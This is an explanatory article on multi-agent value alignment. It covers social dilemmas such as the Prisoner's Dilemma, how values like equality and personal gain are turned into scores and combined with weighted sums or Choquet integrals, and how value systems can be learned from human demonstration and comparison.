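# How groups of AI agents can choose joint actions by shared values

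## Agents, joint actions and shared values

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that act in one environment. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a self-driving car, a trading program, or an assistant that runs on a large language model and books its owner's flights. The outcome depends on what all the agents do. Engineers who want it to respect human values, such as equality or concern for others, have to build those values into the agents or the rules around them, and then get the agents to act on the values together. Success is usually called value alignment, the degree to which behaviour, or a rule, leads to outcomes that a value favours. The second task can fail even if the first succeeds. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), a survey, notes that when agents already share aligned values, problems from game theory,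 the mathematics of choices that depend on one another, can still keep the system as a whole out of line with those values.

### Why an agent cannot choose an outcome alone

Every agent follows a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation the agent may face. If an agent is alone in its world, its policy and chance determine the outcome, which is the state of the world after the action. When there are several agents, the outcome depends on their joint action, the combination of actions they all take at one moment. Two agents with two actions each have four possible joint actions. Ten such agents have 1,024, and each agent chooses only its own action.

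*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that wants to cross several lanes in busy traffic. A second car is willing to make room, but only if the first will move along and not stay in its lane. Whether the first car should start to cross depends on what the second car does, and whether the second should make room depends on what the first does, so an agent with excellent values can rank the four possible outcomes correctly and still not know what to do.

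### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard small example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who are each tempted to testify against the other. *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020) uses a version with two agents, α and β, and the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is α's payoff and the second is β's.

| | β cooperates | β defects |
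|---|---|---|
| **α cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| **α defects** | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

If β cooperates, α gets 6 by cooperating and 9 by defecting. If β defects, α gets 0 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Defecting therefore gives α 3 more points whatever β does, and because the table is symmetric, the same is true for β. Two agents that each maximise their own payoff will both defect and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both cooperated. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if they all act selfishly.

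Game theorists describe the trap using the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. In a single round, each agent's strategy is just its action, so there are only four cells to check. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent can raise its payoff from 6 to 9 by defecting. The two cells where one agent exploits the other are not equilibria either, because the exploited agent can raise its payoff from 0 to 3 by defecting too. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the single round, because an agent that switches alone drops from 3 to 0.

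An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for one agent without being worse for another. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, since mutual cooperation is better for both agents. The other three outcomes are, including the two in which one agent gets 9 and the other gets nothing, because Pareto optimality does not take fairness into account. Montes and Sierra describe Nash equilibria as status quo positions, which persist but are not necessarily best for the group. In this game, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium and the only outcome that is not Pareto optimal.

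The agents play the game repeatedly and add up their points. Over ten rounds, each agent gets 60 points if both always cooperate, 30 if both always defect, and 45 if they take turns exploiting each other. With repetition, a strategy becomes a function from the history of play to the next action, so an agent can respond to a defection in later rounds.

The same structure appears in games that look quite different. In a bargaining game from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), two agents each demand between 0 and 5 units of every item. An agent's reward for an item is its demand times the item's value to it, divided by the larger of 5 and the sum of the two demands. Suppose there are two items, and each agent values its favourite at 4 and the other at 1, with opposite favourites. If each demands all of its favourite and none of the other item, each earns 4. If both demand everything, they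 get half of each item and earn 2.5. An agent that demands everything from a restrained partner earns 4.5 and leaves the partner 2. The payoffs 4.5, 4, 2.5 and 2 correspond in order to 9, 6, 3 and 0 above. Agents trained with the paper's own method learned to cooperate in this game, while agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, did not.

### Teams with a common payoff

Suppose two robots carry a table towards a wall with two doors. If both steer for the same door, each gets a reward of 6. If they choose different doors, each gets 0. The robots form a common-payoff team, in which all agents receive the same reward after every joint action. Neither can gain at the other's expense, so there is no social dilemma. They still have a coordination problem, because the game has two equally good Nash equilibria and each robot has to guess which one the other will choose. A short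 message solves this problem, and so does a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on.

Researchers in multi-agent learning use the phrase "cooperative environment" in two ways, which causes confusion. Some use it for teams with identical rewards. Others use it for any setting in which agents could gain by cooperating, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. A method that does well on teams may fail in such a dilemma, because its agents had no reason to defect when their rewards were identical.

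Dafoe and colleagues sort games by how far the agents' interests coincide, from pure common interest through mixed motives to pure conflict. Pure conflict is rare. If one counts only how the players rank the outcomes, there are 144 distinct games for two players with two actions each, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. Machine-learning research had nevertheless leaned towards games of pure conflict, such as chess, Go and poker. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues sorted papers roughly by keyword and found that 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers were to work on pure conflict, against 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research.

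"Open Problems in Cooperative AI", by Dafoe and colleagues, is the field's founding statement. It defines cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. The paper calls ordinary alignment a "vertical" problem, because the human has priority over the machine and the task is to make the machine's preferences what the human intends. If alignment succeeds, the two have purely common interests. Cooperative AI deals mainly with "horizontal" problems, where several parties have preferences that count and none has priority, so bargaining, trust, credible communication and commitment become central. A researcher can take the side of one individual who wants to cooperate well, or the view of a social planner who shapes the whole population through policies and institutions. Both approaches take the agents' fundamental preferences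 as given. Work on shared values cannot quite do that, because part of its question is what the agents ought to care about.

### Values, goals, preferences and norms

Goals, preferences, values and norms are different things, though people often confuse them in everyday speech. A goal is a particular state that an agent tries to reach, such as 60 points by the tenth round. A preference ranks one thing above another. For example, α may prefer the cell with 9 and 0 to the cell with 6 and 6. A value is a standard for judging outcomes better or worse, such as equality or benevolence, and it explains many preferences. A norm is a rule, imposed on a group, that permits, forbids, taxes or rewards actions. A fine of 4 points for every defection would be a norm.

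The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, describes values as abstract goals that hold across situations, whereas norms and attitudes usually concern specific actions, objects or situations. For example, honesty can matter at work, in sport and among friends, while the norm "declare your income by April" applies in only one situation. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) lists social equality, fairness and helpfulness as examples of values. A value system is a set of values together with their relative importance to a person, agent or group. This relative importance largely determines decisions, because nearly every action serves some values at the expense of others.

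Computer scientists use "norm" a little more narrowly than psychologists do. For Montes and Sierra, norms are constraints that a system's designer imposes from outside and the agents cannot alter, while strategies are part of the agents' own decision-making. Values and norms can therefore diverge. In *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium*, Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues (2026) call a system of people and technology balanced when its members' values align with its governing norms. They do not expect the balance to last, because members come and go and both values and norms change.

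AI researchers borrow Schwartz's list of basic values more readily than any other. He derives ten values from three requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups.

| Value | What it aims at | Side of the circle |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | independent thought and action | openness to change |
| Stimulation | excitement, novelty, challenge | openness to change |
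| Hedonism | pleasure for oneself | openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | personal success by social standards | self-enhancement |
| Power | status, control over people and resources | self-enhancement |
| Security | safety and stability of society, relationships and self | conservation |
| Conformity | restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social expectations | conservation |
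| Tradition | respect for the customs of a culture or religion | conservation |
| Benevolence | the welfare of people one is close to | self-transcendence |
| Universalism | the welfare of all people and of nature | self-transcendence |

The values form a circle, which closes with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbouring values have similar motives, and one action can often serve both. Achievement sits beside power, for example, because pursuing personal success tends to raise one's social position too. Values on opposite sides conflict. Achievement is opposite benevolence because someone intent on their own success is likely to get in the way of actions that help others. The circle can be summarised by two axes, one between openness to change and conservation, and the other between self-enhancement and self-transcendence. The Prisoner's Dilemma lies on the second axis. Montes and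 Sierra measure behaviour in their game against personal gain and equality, which they describe as apparently opposed.

Schwartz (2022) adds that people do pursue opposing values at different times and in different settings, but not in a single act. Similarly, an artificial agent can pursue opposing values over ten rounds of a game, but not in a single round.

In the table, benevolence covers the people one deals with often, while universalism covers everyone, so a team of perfectly benevolent agents might treat outsiders badly. Benevolence and conformity both support cooperation, but according to Schwartz a benevolent person cooperates from an inner motive, and a conforming person does so to avoid bad consequences for themselves. Designers of artificial agents face a similar choice when they decide whether to change what an agent cares about or to penalise what it does.

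The evidence for the circle is broad. Schwartz reports support from samples in 67 nations. When local researchers in 18 countries added values they thought the survey had missed, the analysis found no eleventh basic value. A later version, in *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (2012), divides the same circle into 19 values, and data from 6,059 people in 10 countries supported the finer division. This evidence concerns the values people hold, and it helps engineers less than one might hope. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, consider the theory a good starting point, partly because it treats values as a system whose parts support or oppose one another rather than as a list of preferences. They also grant that it may oversimplify values or overstate how universal they are, and they find the ten values too abstract to link directly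 to behaviour. In their example, a factory pollutes a region but brings it jobs, and one person defends the factory out of concern for the community while another opposes it out of the same concern.

### Three meanings of "shared values"

A group can share values in three senses, and a claim about one may be false of the others.

In the simplest sense, agents share values when they all hold the same value system, but this doesn't guarantee that they will cooperate. Two agents that both value personal gain hold identical value systems, yet they end up with 3 points each because each values its own gain. Two agents that both value the group's total rank the outcomes the same way: 12 points for mutual cooperation, 9 when one exploits the other, and 6 for mutual defection. Each then does better by cooperating whatever the other does, so the dilemma disappears. Two agents that both value equality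 also rank the outcomes the same way, but 3 points each is as equal as 6 points each, so valuing equality gives them no reason to move away from mutual defection.

"Shared" can also mean that agents with different value systems settle on a combined one for the group. Tzeng and Dignum argue that this is normal in social life, and that aligning agents one at a time is insufficient for it. They describe a city planning project in which planners, developers, advocacy groups and residents disagree about land use, environmental protection and economic development, and negotiate until the planner can revise the plan. Osman and d'Inverno (2023), in *Human Values in Multi-Agent Systems*, distinguish aggregation, in which a procedure computes the group's value system from those of its members, from agreement, in which the members reach it themselves through argument and negotiation. Neither has to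 change what any member values privately, so an agent may have to consider both its own value system and the group's when it acts. If the two differ widely, the agent may leave. If it cannot leave, it can recognise the group's values and still decide, for each action, whether to follow them.

In the third sense, a designer chooses a value and imposes it on the agents without their consent. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) do this with civility in the public civility game, described in *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas*. Their agents learn to adhere to the value, and the paper reports social benefits when they do. A designer can also impose a norm without changing the agents' values, and then the agents may share only the behaviour that the norm produces.

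The senses overlap in practice. A company that trains all its agents alike both imposes a value system and makes it common to all of them. But this does not settle who chose the values or whether the agents will coordinate.

### Many steps and several rewards

Most real tasks last longer than one move. The basic model of a single agent acting step by step is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the chances of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the present state and action are all one needs to work out those chances; how the world got there makes no difference. The agent looks for a policy with a high expected return, the total reward that the policy earns on average. (Machine-learning papers often call this quantity "value", a use of the word that has nothing to do with equality or benevolence.)

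A Markov game extends a Markov decision process to several agents. Their joint action determines each agent's own reward and the probability of each next state. If all agents always receive the same reward as each other, the game is a common-payoff team.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can be modelled this way, with the two agents' accumulated winnings as the state. Play starts at (0, 0). If both agents cooperate in the first round, the state becomes (6, 6). If α then defects while β cooperates, it becomes (15, 6), and if both defect in the third round, it becomes (18, 9). The totals do not record who did what in each round, so the state must also include the last joint action if a policy is to respond to a defection in the previous round.

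The model can also represent values if its reward is a vector, with one number for each objective or value, instead of a single number. Suppose α cares about personal gain, measured by its own payoff, and about equality, measured by the negative of the gap between the two payoffs. Mutual cooperation then gives α the vector (6, 0), mutual defection gives (3, 0), and exploiting β gives (9, −9). With one agent, the model is a multi-objective Markov decision process. *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems* (Osman, 2025) describes work with a Barcelona hospital that uses one to help assess entire medical protocols against four values from bioethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice.

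A vector keeps the values separate, so it does not always determine which action is best. For α, mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection because it brings more gain and no less equality. Exploiting β brings α 3 more points than cooperating with it but creates a gap of 9, so the better choice depends on how much each value matters to α.

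## How values are turned into numbers

An agent needs a common scale to weigh 3 extra points against a gap of 9. In *Value alignment* (2021), Sierra, Osman and colleagues put every value on a scale from −1 to 1 and then calculate how well a whole course of events fits a value. Montes and Sierra apply this model to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Preferences between states

As in a Markov game, actions move the world from one state to the next, and each step is a transition. A preference function takes an agent, a value, and the states before and after a transition, and returns a number between −1 and 1. A positive number means the new state is better than the old one with respect to that value, a negative number means it is worse, and 0 means the two are equally good.

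The function depends only on the states before and after a transition, not on how the world got from one to the other. Sierra and colleagues call this a consequentialist view of values, in which an action is as good as the state it produces. Each agent has its own function, so two agents that both value equality can score the same transition differently. The function should depend only on facts relevant to the value. For equality between men and women, these would include whether both receive the same salaries and parental leave, but not whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000.

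Alignment is the average of these preferences. A path is a sequence of transitions, such as ten rounds of a game, and the formula runs over every path the world allows:

alignment = (sum of the preferences over all transitions of all paths) ÷ (number of those transitions)

Sierra and colleagues use the formula to judge norms, which change the transitions between states. For instance, under a 20% income tax, payday leads to a state in which a worker has gained only 80% of the salary. Computing the alignment with and without the tax shows which arrangement fits the value better.

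Even a tiny game has too many paths to go through them all. Two agents with two actions each can play ten rounds in 4¹⁰ ways, or 1,048,576. Sierra and colleagues therefore draw paths of the same length at random and average over those. They used 20,000 paths of ten rounds, and Montes and Sierra used 10,000. Either sample is large enough here, since 10,000 paths give the average for α's personal gain, on the measure described below, with a standard error of about 0.002 when both agents choose between their actions with equal probability.

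The averaging rests on a stronger assumption, that all transitions are equally likely. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, because norms make some states more likely than others and agents rarely choose actions at random. Montes and Sierra avoid the problem by giving each agent a definite strategy and sampling the paths these strategies produce. But both methods weight all rounds equally, so an agent that swings between −1 and 1 gets the same score as one that stays at 0. A designer who cares about stability, or who thinks the distant future matters more than the next round, would have to change the formula.

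### Equality and personal gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma

For equality, Montes and Sierra start from the Gini index, a common measure of inequality. With two agents whose accumulated wealth is x and y, the index is |x − y| ÷ 2(x + y). It is 0 when they have the same amount and ½ when one of them has everything. Stretching this range so that 0 becomes 1 and ½ becomes −1 gives the preference function:

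equality = 1 − 2|x − y| ÷ (x + y)

Here x and y are the totals after the round, and the state before the round does not affect the score. Both agents always get the same equality score because swapping x and y does not change it.

For personal gain, Montes and Sierra rank the four possible payoffs and space them evenly, so that 0, 3, 6 and 9 become −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1. Only the agent's own payoff in the current round counts. How rich it already is makes no difference, and neither does the other agent's payoff. After a first round, the two functions give these scores:

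| First round | Wealth (α, β) | Equality | α's gain | β's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6, 6 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| α cooperates, β defects | 0, 9 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| α defects, β cooperates | 9, 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both defect | 3, 3 | 1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

After the first round, the equality score also depends on earlier rounds. In the earlier three-round example, the agents' wealth went from (6, 6) to (15, 6) to (18, 9), so the equality scores are 1, 1/7 and 1/3, an average of 0.49. α's scores for gain are 1/3, 1 and −1/3, an average of 1/3, while β's average is −1/3. Equality rises from 1/7 to 1/3 in the third round because the gap stays at 9 points while total wealth grows from 21 to 27, which makes the gap a smaller share of the total.

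Over ten rounds, constant cooperation has an alignment of 1 with equality and 1/3 with each agent's gain. Constant defection also has an alignment of 1 with equality, but −1/3 with each agent's gain. If the agents take turns exploiting each other, alignment with gain averages 0 for both. Alignment with equality is then about 0.64, because the agents' wealth is equal only after every second round and the formula includes the rounds in between.

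### From an abstract value to a measurable property

What to measure is fairly obvious in the game, which contains only points, but less obvious in most applications. In *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, Osman and d'Inverno (2024) propose a value taxonomy, a diagram that leads from an abstract value through more specific concepts to properties that a computer can check. Only these properties have a direct computational meaning. A concept can sit under several others. For example, equal treatment is a more specific form of both social justice and equality.

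The running example is uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks, such as borrowing chairs for a party. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, because they didn't want members who kept asking for help and never offered any. The developers then talked to a community of volunteers who support older people. Older people there ask for help and usually don't volunteer, so balanced give and take would have counted them as unfair. The volunteers took fairness to mean spreading the work evenly among those who did it.

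These two ideas of fairness need different data. For give and take, the app can compare how often a member asks for help and how often they offer it. It could also compare requests with how often others chose the member to help, but then people who volunteer and never get picked would lose the right to ask. For an even workload, the app compares the distribution of tasks among volunteers with a perfectly even one and checks that the difference stays below a threshold.

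Each concept and property also has an importance, here a number from −1, for opposition, to 1. These numbers change with the context. The volunteers give an even workload 0.9 and both versions of give and take 0, which in effect removes give and take from their diagram. After seeing the volunteers' idea, the single mothers change their own numbers to 0.8 for requests in proportion to offers and 0.7 for an even workload. Osman and d'Inverno require the importance of a general concept to be some kind of average of the importances of the concepts below it, so the importance of fairness as a whole must lie between those of its least and most important parts.

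*Modelling Human Values for AI Reasoning* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024), a longer version of the work, adds that context can change which values matter at all. The firefighters Osman and d'Inverno worked with in Costa Rica held categorically different values from those in Catalonia. This is one reason the two researchers prefer to ask the people concerned instead of starting from Schwartz's list.

A taxonomy can also make the original model less consequentialist, because a property can refer to an action as well as to its result. A designer can therefore include a rule such as "lying is never acceptable", but then has to decide how much weight to give that property relative to the others.

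Osman and d'Inverno score a community by multiplying the degree to which it satisfies each property by that property's importance, then averaging the products. In their example, a community satisfies the give-and-take property to a degree of 0.5 and the workload property to a degree of 0.9, with importances of 1 and 0.5. The score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) ÷ 2 = 0.475. A community that satisfied both properties perfectly would get only 0.75, because the formula divides by the number of properties rather than their total importance. Comparing scores between communities with different priorities is therefore risky.

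### Adding values together

The uHelp score is a kind of weighted sum, the usual way to combine values. In the game, if α gives equality a weight w and personal gain a weight 1 − w, then after a first round mutual cooperation scores w + (1 − w)/3 for α, and exploiting β scores (1 − w) − w. The two are equal at w = 1/4, so α ranks mutual cooperation above exploitation only when equality has more than a quarter of the weight. With equal weights, mutual cooperation scores 0.67, mutual defection 0.33, exploiting β 0 and being exploited −1.

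The result therefore depends heavily on one number that somebody has to choose. In *Unweighted ranking for value-based decision making with uncertainty*, López-García, Criado and Such (2026) object that fixed weights build the bias of whoever sets them into the result. They propose letting the weights vary within limits and reporting the lowest and highest score each option can reach. If α's weight for equality can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, mutual cooperation scores between 0.47 and 0.67, exploitation between 0 and 0.60, and mutual defection between −0.07 and 0.33. Being exploited scores −1 whatever the weights. α should therefore avoid being exploited, but its choice between mutual cooperation and exploitation depends on priorities it has not settled.

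López-García and colleagues also doubt that people can score moral values exactly, since evidence from psychology suggests that people reason about morality through vague intuitions. They replace exact scores with fuzzy numbers. A fuzzy version of "about 0.6" might treat everything from 0.55 to 0.65 as a full match, with the degree of match falling gradually on either side. This represents uncertainty more faithfully, but someone still has to choose the limits for the weights and the shape of the fuzzy numbers, and an agent that must act still has to turn the ranges into one decision.

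For a group, the designer also chooses whether to combine each agent's values first and then combine the agents' scores, or the other way round. The order doesn't matter if every step is a plain average, as Sierra and colleagues show, but it can matter with other rules. Suppose agent α scores 1 on one value and −1 on another, and agent β scores the reverse. Averaging each agent's values and then taking the lower of the two agents' scores gives 0. Taking the lower score on each value and then averaging gives −1.

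### When values interact

A weighted sum assumes that each value's contribution doesn't depend on the scores of the others. Schwartz's circle suggests that this is often false, since neighbouring values such as achievement and power reflect similar motives. Suppose an action scores 0.9 on achievement, 0.9 on power and 0.3 on universalism. With weights of one third each, the total is 0.70, but two thirds of the weight is on achievement and power, which largely overlap.

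*On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making* (Karanik, Billhardt and colleagues, 2024) uses the Choquet integral to account for interactions between values. The integral requires a weight for every set of values as well as for each value alone. *Aggregation functions for decision making* (2009) gives the conditions on these weights: the empty set has weight 0, the full set has weight 1, and adding a value to a set never lowers its weight. Weights that meet these conditions are called a fuzzy measure. The designer expresses an interaction between two values by giving the pair a weight that is more or less than the sum of their individual weights.

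The calculation starts with the lowest score, which counts in full because all the values reach it. It then adds the difference between that score and the next one up, multiplied by the weight of the set of values that reach the higher score, and repeats this step up to the highest score. In the example above, all three values score at least 0.3, and only achievement and power score 0.6 higher. If the designer gives that pair a weight of 0.5, the total is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60 instead of 0.70.

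If two values have scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the formula gives 0.6 plus 0.2 times the weight of the value that scored 0.8.

| Weight of each value alone | Relation between the values | Result for 0.8 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | independent | 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70 |
| 0.6 | overlapping | 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 |
| 0.3 | complementary | 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.66 |

When values overlap, doing well on one already provides much of what the other would add, so the result moves towards the higher score. Complementary values are worth little without each other, so the result moves towards the lower score. In the first row, the weights add up to 1 and the integral is the mean. More generally, if the weight of every set is the sum of its members' weights, the integral equals the weighted sum. *A Multinomial Probit Model with Choquet Integral and Attribute Cut-offs* (2021) includes an example with three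 attributes in which both methods give 0.315.

The weights can change which option is chosen. A more lopsided option, with scores of 1 and 0.42, beats the option above by 0.77 to 0.72 if the values overlap, but loses to it by 0.59 to 0.66 if they are complementary.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the integral changes the scores for α but leaves their order alone:

| First round | Equality, α's gain | Independent (0.5) | Overlapping (0.6) | Complementary (0.3) |
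|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1, 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Both defect | 1, −1/3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| α exploits β | −1, 1 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.40 |
| β exploits α | −1, −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The score for exploiting β falls most when the values are complementary, because exploitation brings high gain but no equality. A designer can go further and give one value a veto. *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (2008) lists vetoes among the human ways of judging that the integral can represent. If gain on its own has weight 0, the total can never be higher than the equality score, so exploitation stays at −1 however much α earns.

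Karanik and colleagues build their decision model from Schwartz's basic values, a fuzzy measure and the Choquet integral. An agent considers how much each value matters to it, how far an action promotes each value, and how the values interact. The researchers illustrate the model with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where they calculate how well different decisions align with a value system. Testing whether the weights correctly represent how people's values interact would require data about people's judgements, which the game doesn't provide.

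The method also needs many weights. Schwartz's ten values form 1,024 sets, and every set except the empty one and the full one needs its own weight. *A Fuzzy-based Framework to Support Multicriteria Design of Mechatronic Systems* (2020) describes a common shortcut, which allows interactions only between pairs of values. This reduces the count to 55, with ten weights for single values and 45 for pairs. Even 55 is probably more than someone could state with confidence, so researchers also try to learn weights from data.

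### Whether the numbers measure the value

A preference function measures the indicator its designer chose, and the value may involve more than that. Two reasonable indicators of the same value can also rank the same outcomes differently. Suppose that in ten rounds α exploits β three times and both cooperate in the other seven, so they end with 69 and 42 points. In a second history, α exploits β twice and both defect in the other eight, so they end with 42 and 24. Measured by the gap in points, the second history is more equal, with a gap of 18 rather than 27. By Montes and Sierra's formula, the first is more equal, by 0.51 to 0.45, because its gap is a smaller share of a larger total. β, the exploited agent, also has 18 more points in the first history. I don't think the word "equality" settles which indicator is right.

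Designers must also decide whether to score the level of equality or the change in it. Sierra and colleagues define one version of the change as inequality before the round minus inequality after it, where inequality is the gap between the two agents' totals divided by the larger total. Over a whole path, the intermediate terms cancel, so only the inequality at the start and end affects the score. Two agents that take turns exploiting each other for ten rounds therefore score 0, the same as two that always cooperate. On Montes and Sierra's measure, the first pair scores 0.64 and the second scores 1.

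Sierra and colleagues tried four readings of equality in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The first is the change in inequality just described. The second combines equality with the agent's own gain, the third is meant to favour gain only if equality does not fall, and the fourth counts gain alone. They compared three norms: no tax, a tax of one third on every payoff, and an incremental tax that takes 3 points from a payoff of 6, 5 from a payoff of 9, and nothing from payoffs of 0 or 3. When α always cooperated and β chose at random, the incremental tax ranked highest under the first reading, and the three norms tied under the second and third. Under the fourth, no tax ranked highest and the incremental tax lowest.

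The result for the fourth reading of equality is doubtful. An α that always cooperates receives either 6 or 0 without tax, 4 or 0 under the one-third tax, and 3 or 0 under the incremental tax. The fourth formula divides each gain by α's new total, so reducing all of α's payoffs by the same proportion does not change the formula's value, and the three norms should tie. It is safer to conclude only that a norm can look best on one reading of equality and no better than the others on another.

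The main reply to these objections is that people can find errors in an explicit measure. For example, the formula in the third reading takes α's gain as a share of α's new total, subtracts the same quantity for β, and halves the result. If α exploits β when both have 6 points, the formula gives 0.3, although equality has fallen. If both cooperate instead, it gives 0. An agent that followed the formula would prefer exploitation to cooperation, contrary to the description.

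The uHelp example contains a similar mistake. Osman and d'Inverno define balanced give and take as a ratio of requests to offers greater than 1, and their satisfaction score rises with the ratio. A member who asks for help ten times and offers it once therefore scores very well on fairness, while a member who does the opposite scores badly, even though the single mothers wanted to keep out the first kind of member. Inverting the ratio would fix this. The same mistake would be much harder to correct in a system that had learned it from examples, because no single line would contain the definition.

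Both errors appeared in published papers, so writing a measure down does not guarantee that anyone checks it. Osman and d'Inverno's proposal makes checking even harder, because the people concerned discuss and agree on the abstract concepts while engineers define the properties that give those concepts their meaning. The single mothers could say immediately that a member who only takes is unfair, but they would find the error only if someone showed them how the formula scores such a member.

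## Where the shared values come from

Before agents can act on a value system, someone has to find out what each value means in their setting and how much it matters. The uHelp developers asked the people concerned. A program can also infer the answers from what people do or how they compare different courses of events. When people's answers differ, a group that needs a single policy also needs a way to combine them.

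### Learning from a person who can teach

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act, assumes that they act well by their own standards, and looks for a reward function under which those actions would have been the best ones. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two faults in using this method to align a robot with a person. First, a robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning could adopt the owner's reward as its own and try to get coffee for itself, when it should try to get coffee for its owner. This is easy to fix. The second and harder fault is that the method assumes people act as if nobody were learning from them. Someone who makes coffee efficiently never shows the robot where the spare coffee is, or what to do about a pot left on the hotplate.

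Their alternative treats the human and the robot as players in a Markov game who receive the same reward at each step. The reward depends on a parameter, θ, which represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. At each step, both see the state, choose actions and observe each other's action. The robot therefore gains by learning θ and the human gains by teaching it to the robot, although the game has no separate reward for learning or teaching.

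In one of their examples, a human wants paperclips and staples, and each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more. A human acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each is worth only 1. But a robot that sees two staples concludes that the human prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore gives up 0.02 by making one of each in the demonstration, but gains 4.1 from what the robot makes afterwards.

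Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 whatever θ is. These values are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.45. The same calculation for paperclips gives 51/92, or about 0.55. The human should make one of each whenever θ is between these limits, whereas a human who ignored the robot would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated grid world, with 500 random reward functions. A demonstrator that ignored the robot went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map. A teaching demonstrator also visited other rewarding areas, and the robot then did better on all three measures. The robot learned best from the teacher when it expected somewhat imprecise behaviour. If it expected perfection, it couldn't tell apart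 the many reward functions that predicted the same path, and if it expected random movement, it could learn nothing from the path. The demonstrators were programs, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would teach.

The game is also easier to solve than most games with hidden information. Because θ is the only thing the robot doesn't know about the human, the best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's current beliefs about θ, not on the rest of the history. But this solution assumes that the human and the robot agreed on these policies in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call that assumption clearly infeasible in reality and leave the coordination problem to later research.

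The model also has only one human. If two people want different things, the robot cannot share a single reward with both of them, and the incentive to teach honestly disappears. Suppose the robot adopts the average of the θ values that two people demonstrate, and their true values are 0.6 and 0.2. The robot uses 0.4 if both are honest, but if the first person acts as though θ were 1, it uses 0.6, which is what that person wanted. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a robot that serves several people with competing objectives as a possible extension, and compare it to mechanism design, the study of rules that produce good outcomes even when participants pursue their own interests.

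### Learning what values mean and how much they weigh

Even with one human, a learned θ may not show which values the human holds, because a reward function can reproduce someone's choices without any part of it corresponding to a value such as equality or personal gain. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) keeps the values separate. It starts from a list of value names and first learns a reward function for each, which represents what that value means in a particular domain. It then learns how much weight each agent gives to each value.

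The running example is a choice between two routes. The route through the city centre scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, because it is quick but burns a lot of fuel in traffic. The motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4. The driver takes the motorway, even though it is slower and efficiency matters more to them, because its 0.8 advantage in sustainability is larger than its weighted disadvantage of 0.6 in efficiency.

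The example explains why the first step needs amounts. Knowing only that the city route is more efficient and the motorway more sustainable would not determine the driver's choice. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore have experts compare two trajectories, or sequences of states and actions, on one value at a time and give a number y for how much better one is:

y = eᴬ ÷ (eᴬ + eᴮ)

A and B are the alignments of the two trajectories with the value. If they are equal, y is 0.5. If A is higher by 1, y is 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, y is 0.95. Training adjusts a neural network's rewards until they produce the same numbers as the experts gave. Since y depends only on the difference between A and B, the network can at best recover the alignments with the same unknown constant added to each. The constant doesn't change any ranking, as long as a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories.

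People can't usually give such exact numbers. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest asking them to rate each trajectory on a scale and putting the ratings into the formula instead, but the result depends on the scale. Ratings of 4 and 2 give a y of 0.88, but on a scale with twice as many steps, the same judgement could become 8 and 4, which gives 0.98. If experts rated efficiency on the longer scale and sustainability on the shorter one, the network would learn larger rewards for efficiency, and efficiency would influence decisions more than its weight should allow.

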